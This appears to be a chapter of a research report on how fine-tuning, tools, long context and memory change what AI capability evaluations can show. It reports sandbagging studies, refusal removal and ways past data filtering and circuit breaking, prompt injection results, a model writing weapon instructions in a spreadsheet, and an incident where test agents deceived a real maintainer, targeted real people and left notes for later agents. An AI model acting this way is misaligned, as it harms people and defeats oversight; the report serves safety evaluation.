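These experiments may make hidden abilities look too easy to recover, because Greenblatt and colleagues hid them by fine-tuning, which further fine-tuning can easily undo. In very small models that had the lock from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as much data, though still not much. Fine-tuning also does not always reveal an ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that training models to comply with harmful requests was not enough to bring out abilities they were deliberately hiding. It also warns that fine-tuning a reasoning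 model on examples written by a different model could disrupt the way it works, which might lower its score.

Evaluators with access to a model's internal workings may not need fine-tuning. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) studied eleven password-locked models with up to 32 billion parameters. Adjusting one component of each model's internal activity to match its honest behaviour recovered between 94% and 101% of the performance gap without changing any weights. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the component. However, the component differed depending on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the underperformance, which evaluators of a real model might not know.

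### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how much harm a capable attacker could do with them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They further trained a near-final version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system.

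Wallace and colleagues first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to 0% while preserving its general abilities. They then trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity. The biology version learned to use a web browser while working on public and internal biology datasets. The model was furthest behind experts at debugging laboratory protocols, so the researchers had another model, o3, insert errors into published protocols for the biology version to find. The cybersecurity version trained on 264 capture-the-flag exercises with a terminal, standard security software and a browser.

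They compared the results with o3's, which OpenAI had judged to be below the High level of its Preparedness Framework in both fields. For biology, they also tested three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) without fine-tuning them.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit biological knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
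| Finding errors in protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from all three |
| Troubleshooting laboratory work | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Outside biology tests by SecureBio, on average | About level | 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
| Professional capture-the-flag exercises | Lower | Not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

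Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available in open models but would not significantly advance them. They also found that no model in the study came close to the High level in cybersecurity. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead with the release.

Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. On the long-answer test, for instance, the released model scored zero only because it always refused, while the fine-tuned model scored higher than the experts, who got about 20%.

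In cybersecurity, the model had no refusals to remove, and fine-tuning improved its results on the professional exercises only slightly, within the margin of error. The model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4%. Most of its failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches, which have little to do with security. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts did not help either, and no other method the researchers tried added more than four percentage points.

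Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models they compared with gpt-oss, so they probably understated what those models could do and erred on the side of caution by overstating how much gpt-oss would add. But developers who rely on this kind of comparison can approve a long series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, and Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that absolute risk matters too. They judged absolute risk mainly by comparison with o3, which may not have been far below OpenAI's High threshold, since OpenAI had recently begun treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

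### Removing knowledge before training

OpenAI had also cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining data by about half. This apparently made little difference, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that was trained without the same cut. Removing nearly all the relevant text might work better.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents containing terms associated with biological threats from a pretraining collection, about 8% of it in the strictest version. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, small enough to train from scratch, on what was left. These models scored much lower than a model trained on the unfiltered data on questions about biology relevant to weapons, a proxy for actually dangerous knowledge, and showed no apparent loss in unrelated subjects.

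O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of scientific text about the missing subjects, for up to 10,000 training steps. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it throughout, whereas earlier safeguards that developers had added after pretraining typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge.

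The test stopped at 10,000 steps, so it didn't establish how much more training would have been enough. It took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and a determined attacker could easily afford to train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to get than computing time. The dataset and tests they relied on cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material might require scarcer expertise.

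The filtered models did far better when they could read the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and put the relevant abstract in the prompt, as a search tool might. Both the filtered and unfiltered models then did well. The filtered models had not learned the facts, but they could understand a passage that contained them.

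A second safeguard, circuit breaking, had the opposite weakness. It trains a finished model so that dangerous subjects disrupt the model's internal processing. The training kept models from using the abstracts, but fine-tuning soon undid it.

| Safeguard | Fine-tuning on the missing subject | Answer supplied in the prompt | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Substantial resistance to 10,000 steps | Fails | Fails |
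| Circuit breaking | Fails much sooner | Holds | Fails |
| Filtering and circuit breaking | Substantial resistance to 10,000 steps | Holds | Fails |

This pattern makes sense if answering a question takes two steps, finding the fact and using it. Filtering removes the fact from the model's memory but leaves its reading ability intact. An attacker who uses fine-tuning to restore that memory must teach the model a whole subject, because nobody knows in advance which facts it will need. A search tool only has to supply the fact the current question requires. Circuit breaking blocks the second step but leaves the fact stored in the weights, so the attacker only has to remove the block. An attacker who can both supply the missing fact and remove the block gets past both safeguards.

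An assessment that tested a filtered model only without search, or only before fine-tuning, could therefore miss the configuration that matters. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the retrieval result is less alarming than it may look, because a person who can search for a harmful fact doesn't need the model to find it. The danger is greater when the model can combine facts in ways the person could not. Their study provides little evidence about that ability because it tested small models on multiple-choice questions.

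*DETER* (2026) cites Rathi and Radford (2026), who found that filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents preserved more useful knowledge and worked better as models grew. *DETER* itself tries to make the missing subject harder to teach later, so it targets fine-tuning instead of retrieval.

### Does the evaluators' own fine-tuning settle the matter?

A developer might argue that fine-tuning access cannot make its assessment out of date, because the evaluators already fine-tuned the model as well as any outsider could. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss strongly supports this argument. Few attackers have OpenAI's budget or reinforcement learning expertise, yet its cybersecurity training achieved little.

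The argument is much weaker if the outsider has better data. Wallace and colleagues admit that their own data was fairly small and included no real attacks on previously unknown software flaws. Goemans and colleagues had already listed a state's private database of vulnerabilities as a reason the argument could fail. The password-locked experiments also suggest that more training on mediocre examples cannot make up for a lack of good ones.

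Better data does not always help, though. The cybersecurity version of gpt-oss failed mainly because it managed time and used tools poorly, so a private database might not have changed its results much. As in the five-step example, the data would have improved a step that was not the weakest. If a later scaffold fixed these problems, security knowledge could become the weakest step, and the same database would then matter more. Better data seems more likely to help in biology, where the model's greatest weakness was finding mistakes in laboratory work. An organisation with years of records of failed experiments might train it better than OpenAI could with artificial errors.

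Evaluators can get some idea of the remaining risk by fine-tuning the model on a tenth of their data, then a third, then all of it. If the score is still rising when they use all the data, an outsider with more data would probably do better, and the margin should allow for that. If the score has leveled off, this suggests that more data of the same kind wouldn't help much, but different data still might.

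A score of zero after reinforcement learning calls for particular caution, because the model may lack the ability or may only have had no successes to learn from during training. An outsider could use a few good examples to help the model start succeeding, and reinforcement learning might then improve it further. Greenblatt and colleagues found that combining mediocre examples with reinforcement learning often produced good results faster than reinforcement learning alone.

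Greenblatt and colleagues caution that fine-tuning a model to reveal its abilities does not show what it could gain from tools, scaffolds or a training run large enough to teach new skills. Cursor's model went through such a run. During its reinforcement learning, the average success rate rose, and so did the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed. That chance should have risen little if training had only made the model more consistent at problems it could already solve occasionally, so Cursor takes the rise as evidence that the model was reaching new solutions. The evidence is suggestive, but the model might have found the same solutions before training if it had been given a thousand attempts instead of a handful.

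The amount of training is also a poor guide to how much a model has changed. Cursor needed a huge training run, but training on a single example was often enough to unlock a password-locked model. A legal threshold based on a downstream developer's computation would cover Cursor's run but not the unlocking.

The evaluators' fine-tuning therefore covers some actors much better than others. A novice with public data is unlikely to beat OpenAI's researchers at fine-tuning, but could use a model that someone else has trained. Wallace and colleagues note that people already publish versions of open models with the refusals removed, and someone could publish a version with better biological skills just as easily. Once that happens, the evaluators have to match the most capable person willing to share such a model, even if the risk model is about a novice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global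 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that established methods cannot give high-confidence estimates of a model's worst case.

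## What do code execution, web access and computer use change?

Unlike fine-tuning, giving a model a code interpreter, a browser or control of a computer does not change its weights. In each case, the scaffold carries out the model's requests and returns the results, which differ between the three tools.

### What each tool supplies

Code execution gives a model exact results. A model that works through a long calculation in text can make a mistake at any step, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. If it writes a short program instead, the computer does the calculation, and the model only has to set the problem up correctly. The computer also returns error messages, which the model can use to correct its mistakes and try again, as GPT-5.2 did with the Lean compiler.

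Web access gives a model facts missing from its own knowledge, which stops at the date its training data ends and is patchy on subjects that few people have written about. A search tool takes the model's query and returns a list of pages, which the model can open, read and use to write a better query. The model can then answer questions about last week's news or a detail that appears in a single obscure paper, but it can also repeat false claims from the pages it reads.

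Computer use lets a model operate programs and websites through the screen. Many of these have no programming interface through which other software can send them commands. The scaffold sends the model a picture of the screen, and the model replies with an action, such as clicking at a given point or typing a word. The scaffold then performs the action and sends a new picture. The process is slow, and one misread button can make the task fail, but in principle it works with anything that a person can operate.

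OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) explains why the company combined these tools. Of OpenAI's earlier products, Operator could click and type on websites but could not carry out a long analysis, while deep research could write long reports but could not reach pages behind a login. ChatGPT agent put both on one virtual computer, along with a terminal and connectors, which link it to services such as Gmail and Google Drive. It can download a file in the browser, process it in the terminal and check the result on screen. A user can also log in to a site and then hand control back to the agent.

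### The same model with and without a tool

To measure what a tool adds, evaluators need to give one model the same test with the tool and without it. Three pairs of scores that OpenAI published in 2025 meet this condition, or nearly:

| Model and test | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| o3 on SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 49% | 95.4% (browsing) |
| o3 on PersonQA (public facts about people) | 59% | 96.6% (browsing) |
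| ChatGPT agent on SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets) | 35.3% | 45.5% (direct editing of the files) |

The scores without browsing come from the system card OpenAI published with o3 in April. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published three months later, reports the scores with browsing and attributes the improvement to it. The model may have changed slightly in between, but hardly enough to explain a gain of 46 points. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers fell from 51% to under 5%. These tests are close to the best case for a browser because they ask for isolated facts that someone has put online.

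o3 could already search the web in ChatGPT on the day it came out. The 49% in its system card therefore described a configuration with fewer tools than the product offered. That does little harm in a test of general knowledge. A test of dangerous knowledge run in the same way could badly mislead a reader who took the score as a description of the product.

The spreadsheet gain is smaller, but the comparison is better controlled because OpenAI tested the same agent with and without direct access to the files. People score about 71% on this benchmark, and the agent still scored lower with direct access, so file access was not the only obstacle.

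Browsing can also make no difference. ChatGPT agent and o3 did no better with it on PaperBench, which asks a model to reproduce published AI research from scratch, even though the code for those papers was online. It also didn't help with multiple-choice questions from OpenAI's interviews for research engineers. But OpenAI reported "some uplift" from browsing on questions about the unwritten, practical side of making biological threats. Browsing seems to help most when the model lacks a fact that it can look up, and least when the task is a long piece of engineering.

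A tool can change what a test measures. OpenAI (2025) announced that, with a Python interpreter, o4-mini got 99.5% and o3 got 98.4% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils. It warned readers not to compare these scores with those of models that had no tools, because a computer makes the exam much easier. A program can try thousands of candidate answers in a second, so a high score achieved this way is poor evidence of mathematical insight, though that doesn't matter to someone who only wants the problem solved.

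### When browsing finds the answers

A model with a browser may find the solutions to its own test, because researchers post sample problems on blogs and people discuss the answers. OpenAI calls this contamination. It blocks websites where it has caught models cheating, has a second model read everything the tools return, and counts any attempt that looks suspicious as wrong.

Contamination can affect whether a score falls above or below a threshold. In one biology test, OpenAI inserts serious errors into published laboratory protocols and asks how to fix them. The median score of 19 scientists with doctorates was 42%. In April 2025, OpenAI reported 43% for a version of o3 with browsing and without trained refusals. By July, it had removed more of the contamination, and o3's score had dropped below the scientists' median.

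Undetected cheating makes a score too high, so a claim that the model lacks a capability is, if anything, too cautious when based on that score. Marking every suspicious attempt as wrong can make the score too low. Anthropic encountered this problem in early 2026 with its model Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. An improved check flagged 11 problems that a team of agents had solved by unintended means. Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and ran those problems again, and the agents still solved eight of them. The overall score fell only from 86.8% to 86.6%, but wrongly discarding eight successes could matter a great deal on a short test of dangerous tasks.

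For cyberattack exercises, OpenAI focused on results without browsing, because the exercises are public and a model might find the solutions online. But ChatGPT agent can always browse, so the scores describe a configuration that no customer had. They also leave out whatever an attacker's agent might gain from reading documentation or reports of known flaws. Unpublished questions are a better solution, because the browser can stay on. OpenAI used them to test practical biological knowledge and virology. They take more work to write, and evaluators have to keep them secret.

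Looking up an answer is sometimes a legitimate way to complete a task. If the web contains the instructions an attacker needs, a model that finds them has completed that step of the attack. But if the answer is online only because somebody published the test, the score overstates how well the model would do on a real problem.

### From o3 to ChatGPT agent

OpenAI (2025) released o3 on 16 April 2025 and judged it below the High threshold in all three fields its policy covers: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. On 17 July it launched ChatGPT agent, which ran on a new model from the same family, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. Fortune (2025) reported that no earlier OpenAI product had received that rating for biological risk, and took the rating to mean that the model could give novices meaningful help.

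OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, which is its threshold for High. It described the High rating as a precaution. Its earlier models had been "on the cusp" of High, and the new one was somewhat better. OpenAI argued that several recent steps, each of which looked minor by itself, could together take a model over the threshold.

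The test results were mixed:

| Test | ChatGPT agent compared with o3 |
|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 private questions | No higher than earlier models |
| Fixing errors in laboratory protocols | Higher, but below the median expert |
| Hard virology questions that o3 usually failed | Also failed |
| Biology questions that needed a thorough literature search | 4 of 10 correct, against an average of 1.5 |
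| Capture-the-flag exercises, 12 attempts each | About level |
| Attacks on two simulated networks, unaided | Neither model succeeded |

The clearest gain was in the literature questions, which came from SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk. Eight of its staff used a version of the agent without trained refusals. They found that it performed about as well as o3 overall, but better on tasks that involved gathering and analysing several sources. They judged this ability particularly useful to a malicious actor. The agent also got past an error that had commonly stopped earlier models in a computer-based task about acquiring pathogens, though it only partly completed the task.

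The test had only ten questions, so even if the agent had just o3's average 15% chance of getting each one right, it would still get four or more right about one time in twenty. SecureBio had also picked questions that o3 typically got wrong, which tends to make o3 look slightly worse than it is. The result is consistent with the agent being a better research tool, but it can't support a precise estimate.

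Seven other experts spent three to five hours each with the agent. They rated its answers to ordinary questions as close to a specialist's, but found it weaker at tasks that required it to act, partly because of technical glitches. They expected it to be a great help to graduate students who had laboratory experience. They also found wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

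OpenAI also ran a trial in which people with no background in biology answered written questions about two known biological agents, with and without ChatGPT agent. The average score on one quiz was 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it, and on the other it was 36.9% with it and 37.8% without. OpenAI had designed the trial to detect only a large effect and found none. The participants used a pre-release version of the product, and OpenAI reported the trial as a test of its safeguards, so the results are weak evidence of what ChatGPT agent could do without those safeguards.

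### Why the case does not isolate the tools

ChatGPT agent did not have o3's weights, so this was not a case of a browser and a terminal pushing an existing model over a threshold. In a podcast by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, members of the OpenAI team said they trained the new model by reinforcement learning across thousands of virtual machines, so that it learned for itself how best to use its tools. That training presumably accounts for some of its advantage in searching the literature.

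At launch, o3 could already search the web and run Python, and OpenAI had trained it to decide when to do so. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) shows that an early version of o3, optimised for browsing, was already doing research on the internet in February. The agent added a more capable browser, a terminal, connectors and one computer on which they all worked together. The comparison is therefore between a model with some tools and a further-trained model with more of them.

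If o3 was nearly at the High threshold, a small improvement from any source could have changed the decision. OpenAI later also treated gpt-5-thinking, a general reasoning model, as High in biology and chemistry, which suggests that its models were approaching that threshold with or without the agent's particular tools.

Some published comparisons have the same weakness. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the agent's model scored 27.4% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, against 19.3% for o4-mini and 10.3% for what was apparently o3. According to OpenAI's footnote, the agent had a browser, a terminal and up to 128,000 tokens for each answer. The older models could run Python scripts but had no browser or terminal, were limited to 100,000 tokens, and were tested by a different organisation. It is therefore impossible to tell from these scores how much of the gap comes from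 the tools.

SpreadsheetBench scores roughly separate the effect of file access from the effects of training and other tools. On the same kind of computer, o3 scored 23.3%, the agent 35.3%, and the agent with direct access to the files 45.5%. The last ten points come from file access alone, while the first twelve combine the new training with any difference in the other tools. To separate those two effects, OpenAI would have had to test o3 with the agent's tools and the agent's model with o3's tools. It published no results from such tests for biology.

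The cybersecurity tests come closer to measuring the model apart from its tools, because OpenAI gave every model the same computer with the same standard security software. The near-equal scores therefore suggest that the new training added little to the model's cybersecurity skills. The tests don't show what the product's own tools would have added.

One part of those tests does show how much a missing piece of software can matter. OpenAI had each model attack two simulated networks under three conditions: unaided, with a rough plan, and with part of a program that solves the exercise. None of o3, o4-mini and ChatGPT agent could complete either attack unaided or with the plan, even with 12 attempts. With the partial program, all three solved both exercises with high accuracy. This is an extreme case of the chain with a weak step. The people who wrote the program knew the solution to that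 particular network, and an attacker facing an unfamiliar one would have no such help. General-purpose attack software would presumably help less.

The configuration also changed during testing. Partway through SecureBio's work, the agent apparently stopped running long chains of searches and calculations and began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning. It then scored below o3 on two sets of biology questions. An evaluator with only those results would have concluded that the new tools made the model worse.

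OpenAI also launched the agent with restrictions that it said it might revisit. The terminal could fetch only certain images, datasets and associated information from the internet, and ChatGPT's memory feature was off. Relaxing either restriction would create a configuration that the July tests did not fully cover. OpenAI described its results as a lower bound that other scaffolds, longer runs or further fine-tuning might exceed.

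### Misuse through a graphical interface

A new way of operating a computer can also weaken a model's refusals. Anthropic reported an example in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* describes pilot tests in which the model worked through a graphical interface. In one test, it used a spreadsheet to write detailed instructions for making mustard gas, and in another it kept accounts for a criminal gang. Anthropic wrote that some kinds of misuse were "absent or much rarer in text-only interactions" and concluded that its standard alignment training probably works less well in graphical settings.

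The spreadsheet gave the model no new knowledge of chemistry, so the finding concerns the model's safeguards, not any claim that it lacks a capability. The finding undermines arguments that cite refusal rates in chat as evidence that the product is safe, because those rates do not carry over when the model sees a half-finished spreadsheet instead of a plain request. The Decoder suggests that models learn to refuse in conversation and that this habit transfers only partly to work with tools.

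Anthropic found similar results when it ran the tests on the previous model, Opus 4.5. The weakness had therefore existed for at least one generation before Anthropic found it by building tests for the graphical interface. A separate Anthropic report, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, describes the problem more mildly, saying that the models supported such efforts "in small ways". The tests were pilots, so they are better evidence that the gap exists than of its size. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model it had tested. That is an overall result, so the gap between chat and graphical use may have narrowed, or cooperation may have fallen in both while the gap remained.

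Web access creates another problem for safeguards, because people other than the user can put text in front of the model. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page in the hope that a visiting agent will follow them. In OpenAI's test, ChatGPT agent resisted 67% of attacks that tried to make it fetch private data and pass it on, while an earlier version of Operator that ran on o3 had resisted 75%. The test covered only the model's own behaviour, without the product's filters and requests for confirmation. These attacks can also do more damage when the agent has more tools. For example, an injected instruction can lead to theft if the model is logged in to someone's email, but is only a nuisance if the model can do nothing but write.

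### Live internet access in AISI's tests

Unlike most tools, internet access lets a model obtain further affordances, such as accounts, files and contact with strangers. In the terms of Sharkey and colleagues, it greatly enlarges the model's reachable capabilities. The AI Security Institute (AISI) saw an unplanned demonstration of this in July 2026 and described it the following month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, evaluators ran seven models on simulated networks 122 times. They deliberately gave the agents internet access so that the agents could download tools, and they switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

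In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test that targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to put pressure on the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of actual harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
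|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The nine runs out of 43, about one in five, do not show how often Mythos 5 behaves this way, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort and the runs were not independent. Although no evaluator had given the agents a way to communicate, some used ordinary internet access to leave accounts and instructions on a public website, where later agents found and used them.

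AISI reported no runs without internet access for comparison, though agents in such runs could not have acted on the live internet at all. It also lacked more useful comparisons, so it cannot tell from these runs whether the filters would have stopped the behaviour, or whether a connection limited to downloading tools would have prevented it. The agents had not been told to stay off the internet or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution. That cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

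The incident is stronger evidence of what the models will do than of what they can achieve. The runs show that Mythos 5, equipped in this way, can research strangers, invent identities and keep up a deception over many steps. It is unknown whether such an attempt would succeed against a less careful maintainer. It is also unclear how far the model understood that its targets were real, as AISI acknowledges in a passage of its technical report that Willison quotes. A model that believed everything was part of the exercise might behave differently in ordinary use. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

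Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that AISI had switched on the internet connection itself, so the agents did not break out of anything. AISI had judged the risk of an open connection acceptable for earlier models. The access stayed the same as the models improved, and AISI says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. It says it will require a specific justification each time it grants internet access in future tests.

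## What do longer context and memory change?

A longer context window or a stored memory changes what a model can read without changing its weights. In AISI's tests, the instructions that agents left online helped later agents in the same way.

### Teaching a model through its input

In-context learning means picking up a task from material in the input. For example, a user might paste in twenty solved problems and then ask the model to solve another. A language model bases each word it writes on all the text before it, so the solved problems influence the answer even though the model's weights don't change. The effect ends when the user starts a new conversation without the solved problems.

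The size of the context window limits how much a user can teach this way. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens and GPT-4o 128,000, according to *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025). *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) puts Gemini 1.5 Pro's limit at one million. If a worked solution takes 1,000 tokens, these windows hold about 2, 128 and 1,000 solutions.

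In an early systematic study, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) found that models performed much better when prompts contained hundreds or thousands of examples instead of only a few. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the performance of such prompts as competitive with fine-tuning. If a developer denies users fine-tuning access, they may therefore still get some of its effect with a long prompt.

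Chung and colleagues' own results were more mixed. On geometry problems, the reasoning model Qwen3-14B scored 66.2% with 16 worked examples and 73.1% with 128. With reasoning switched off, it scored 65.8% with the same 128 examples. Models without built-in reasoning often got worse at such problems as the number of examples grew. The order of the examples also mattered more in longer prompts, and choosing examples that resembled the question didn't help. An evaluator who sees no improvement from one set of 128 examples therefore knows little about how a better set would perform.

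A user can also supply a manual. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash a grammar book for Kalamang, a newly documented language missing from its training data. Its translations from English scored 11.0 out of 100 for quality without the book and 34.4 with it. The book's example sentences and word lists alone gave 30.8, and its explanations alone gave 22.6. When the examples were laid out word by word, adding the explanations raised the score by less than one point. The whole book did not fit in Llama 3.1's window of 128,000 tokens.

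Newer models still struggle with long, unfamiliar material. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,899 tasks that depend on invented or obscure texts, such as the laws of a fictional country or the documentation for a fleet of delivery drones. GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the tasks with the texts and less than 1% without them. Missing a single requirement, sometimes only one about format, counted as failing the task. By May 2026, GPT-5.4 had the top score, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest.

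Most of these failures occurred because the models ignored or misapplied what the text said. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried twelve methods, including ways of searching, reorganising and checking the text, and found that they improved little on giving the model the full text. Scores also fell as inputs got longer, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored more than 20 points lower on the longest inputs than on the shortest. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer a multiple-choice question from one abstract, but following a long procedure is clearly harder. A model with a million-token window may therefore be unable to learn all the material that fits in it.

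Long inputs have also weakened models' refusals, a vulnerability that *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) examines.

### One model, two scores

In September 2026, on the day OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, the non-profit ARC Prize published two sets of scores for the model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple turn-based games. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with the number people need, so 60% does not mean that the model finished 60% of the games.

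Testers often call the scaffold around a model a harness. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

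The best score was 62.7% with the first harness and 99.9% with the second, but these came from different settings for how much the model reasons. The full results allow a comparison at each setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
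| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 to 81 points. ARC Prize's policy is to test with a single run, so small differences within a column mean little. This may partly explain why Astra did worse with low effort than with none. The gap between the columns is far too large and consistent to be due to variation between runs.

OpenAI had described the cause in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction,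 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra later showed the same pattern.

Astra could apparently work out the rules and plan moves well enough, but the weak step in the chain was memory, as it often lost what it had learned before it could use it. The two settings fixed that step without adding any information about the games, unlike the hand-made harness that The Decoder described in March. With that harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness was designed for and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

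Part of the gap may arise because the Standard harness is a poor fit for OpenAI's models. It removes their earlier reasoning, which OpenAI keeps in view during training. It is also unclear how much each setting contributed, because neither organisation published separate scores for the two.

ARC Prize wants one interface for all models so that it can compare them fairly, and Astra's lower score is the right one for that purpose. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%.

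For an inability claim, the higher score matters. As TNW notes, any developer can use the features in OpenAI's adapter, so the claim has to cover configurations that use them. Suppose this had been a test of a dangerous capability, with a threshold of 80%. On the day of release, an evaluator with only the Standard harness would have reported a score 17 points below the threshold, when customers could already pass it by changing two settings.

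The better configuration was also cheaper at every level of effort. On the games that both harnesses solved, it used 49% fewer tokens. One of the triggers for reopening an assessment in the EU's code of practice is that a model uses more computation to answer. A rule with only that trigger would not have reopened the assessment in this case.

### Why the puzzles say little about dangerous tasks

ARC-AGI-3 is designed to require no specialised knowledge. ARC Prize says the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. A player can test a guess at once, and a wrong move does little harm. But someone trying to grow a pathogen may wait days to learn that a step failed, and may not learn why. Someone attacking a company's network also has to avoid being noticed.

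Better memory also helps only when forgetting is what limits the model. It would not have given the biology version of gpt-oss the laboratory experience it lacked. A long intrusion into a computer network seems more likely to benefit, since the attacker has to keep track of many machines, passwords and failed attempts. That is a reason to run cyber evaluations with context management on, but the gain in a puzzle game can't be used to estimate the gain in those evaluations.

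### Memory between tasks

The adapter preserved Astra's reasoning within a game. Persistent memory keeps information even after a task or conversation ends. The scaffold saves notes, preferences or instructions for doing a job, and later puts the relevant ones back into the context window.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, gives a formula that covers both memory and further training:

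> (θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, *s* for everything the scaffold has stored, *e* for new experience, and *U* for the procedure that turns experience into changes. With persistent memory, θ stays fixed and only *s* changes. The paper names Claude Cowork and Codex as current products that work this way, using stored memories and reusable skills.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested systems with and without their earlier experience in six fields, including sales forecasting, poker and querying a database whose columns had obscure names. They measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

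> gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 40 out of 100 without its history and 55 with it, it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best average gain, 25.4%, with its entire history left in the context window. With a notepad it maintained itself, it gained 18.2%. For GPT-5.4, the dedicated memory system Mem0 matched the full history at about 20%, while another, ACE, gained only 8.6% and cost over three times as much. Some stored notes did harm. For instance, the researchers renamed tables and changed formats halfway through the database task, and systems often retained information that was no longer true.

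The gains behind these averages varied widely between tasks. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, gained 65.1% on sales forecasting, while the system with the best average gained almost nothing at poker. A system with a modest average gain could therefore still improve greatly on one dangerous task. Each sequence also contained only tens of problems, far less experience than an agent might collect in months of use.

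### Learning that changes the weights

A model could also keep training while people use it, so that θ changes as well as *s*. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that current evaluation could not handle this. An institute tests a model and reports what it can do, and the report is useful because customers get the same model. If the weights change with every conversation, customers soon have a different model from the one tested.

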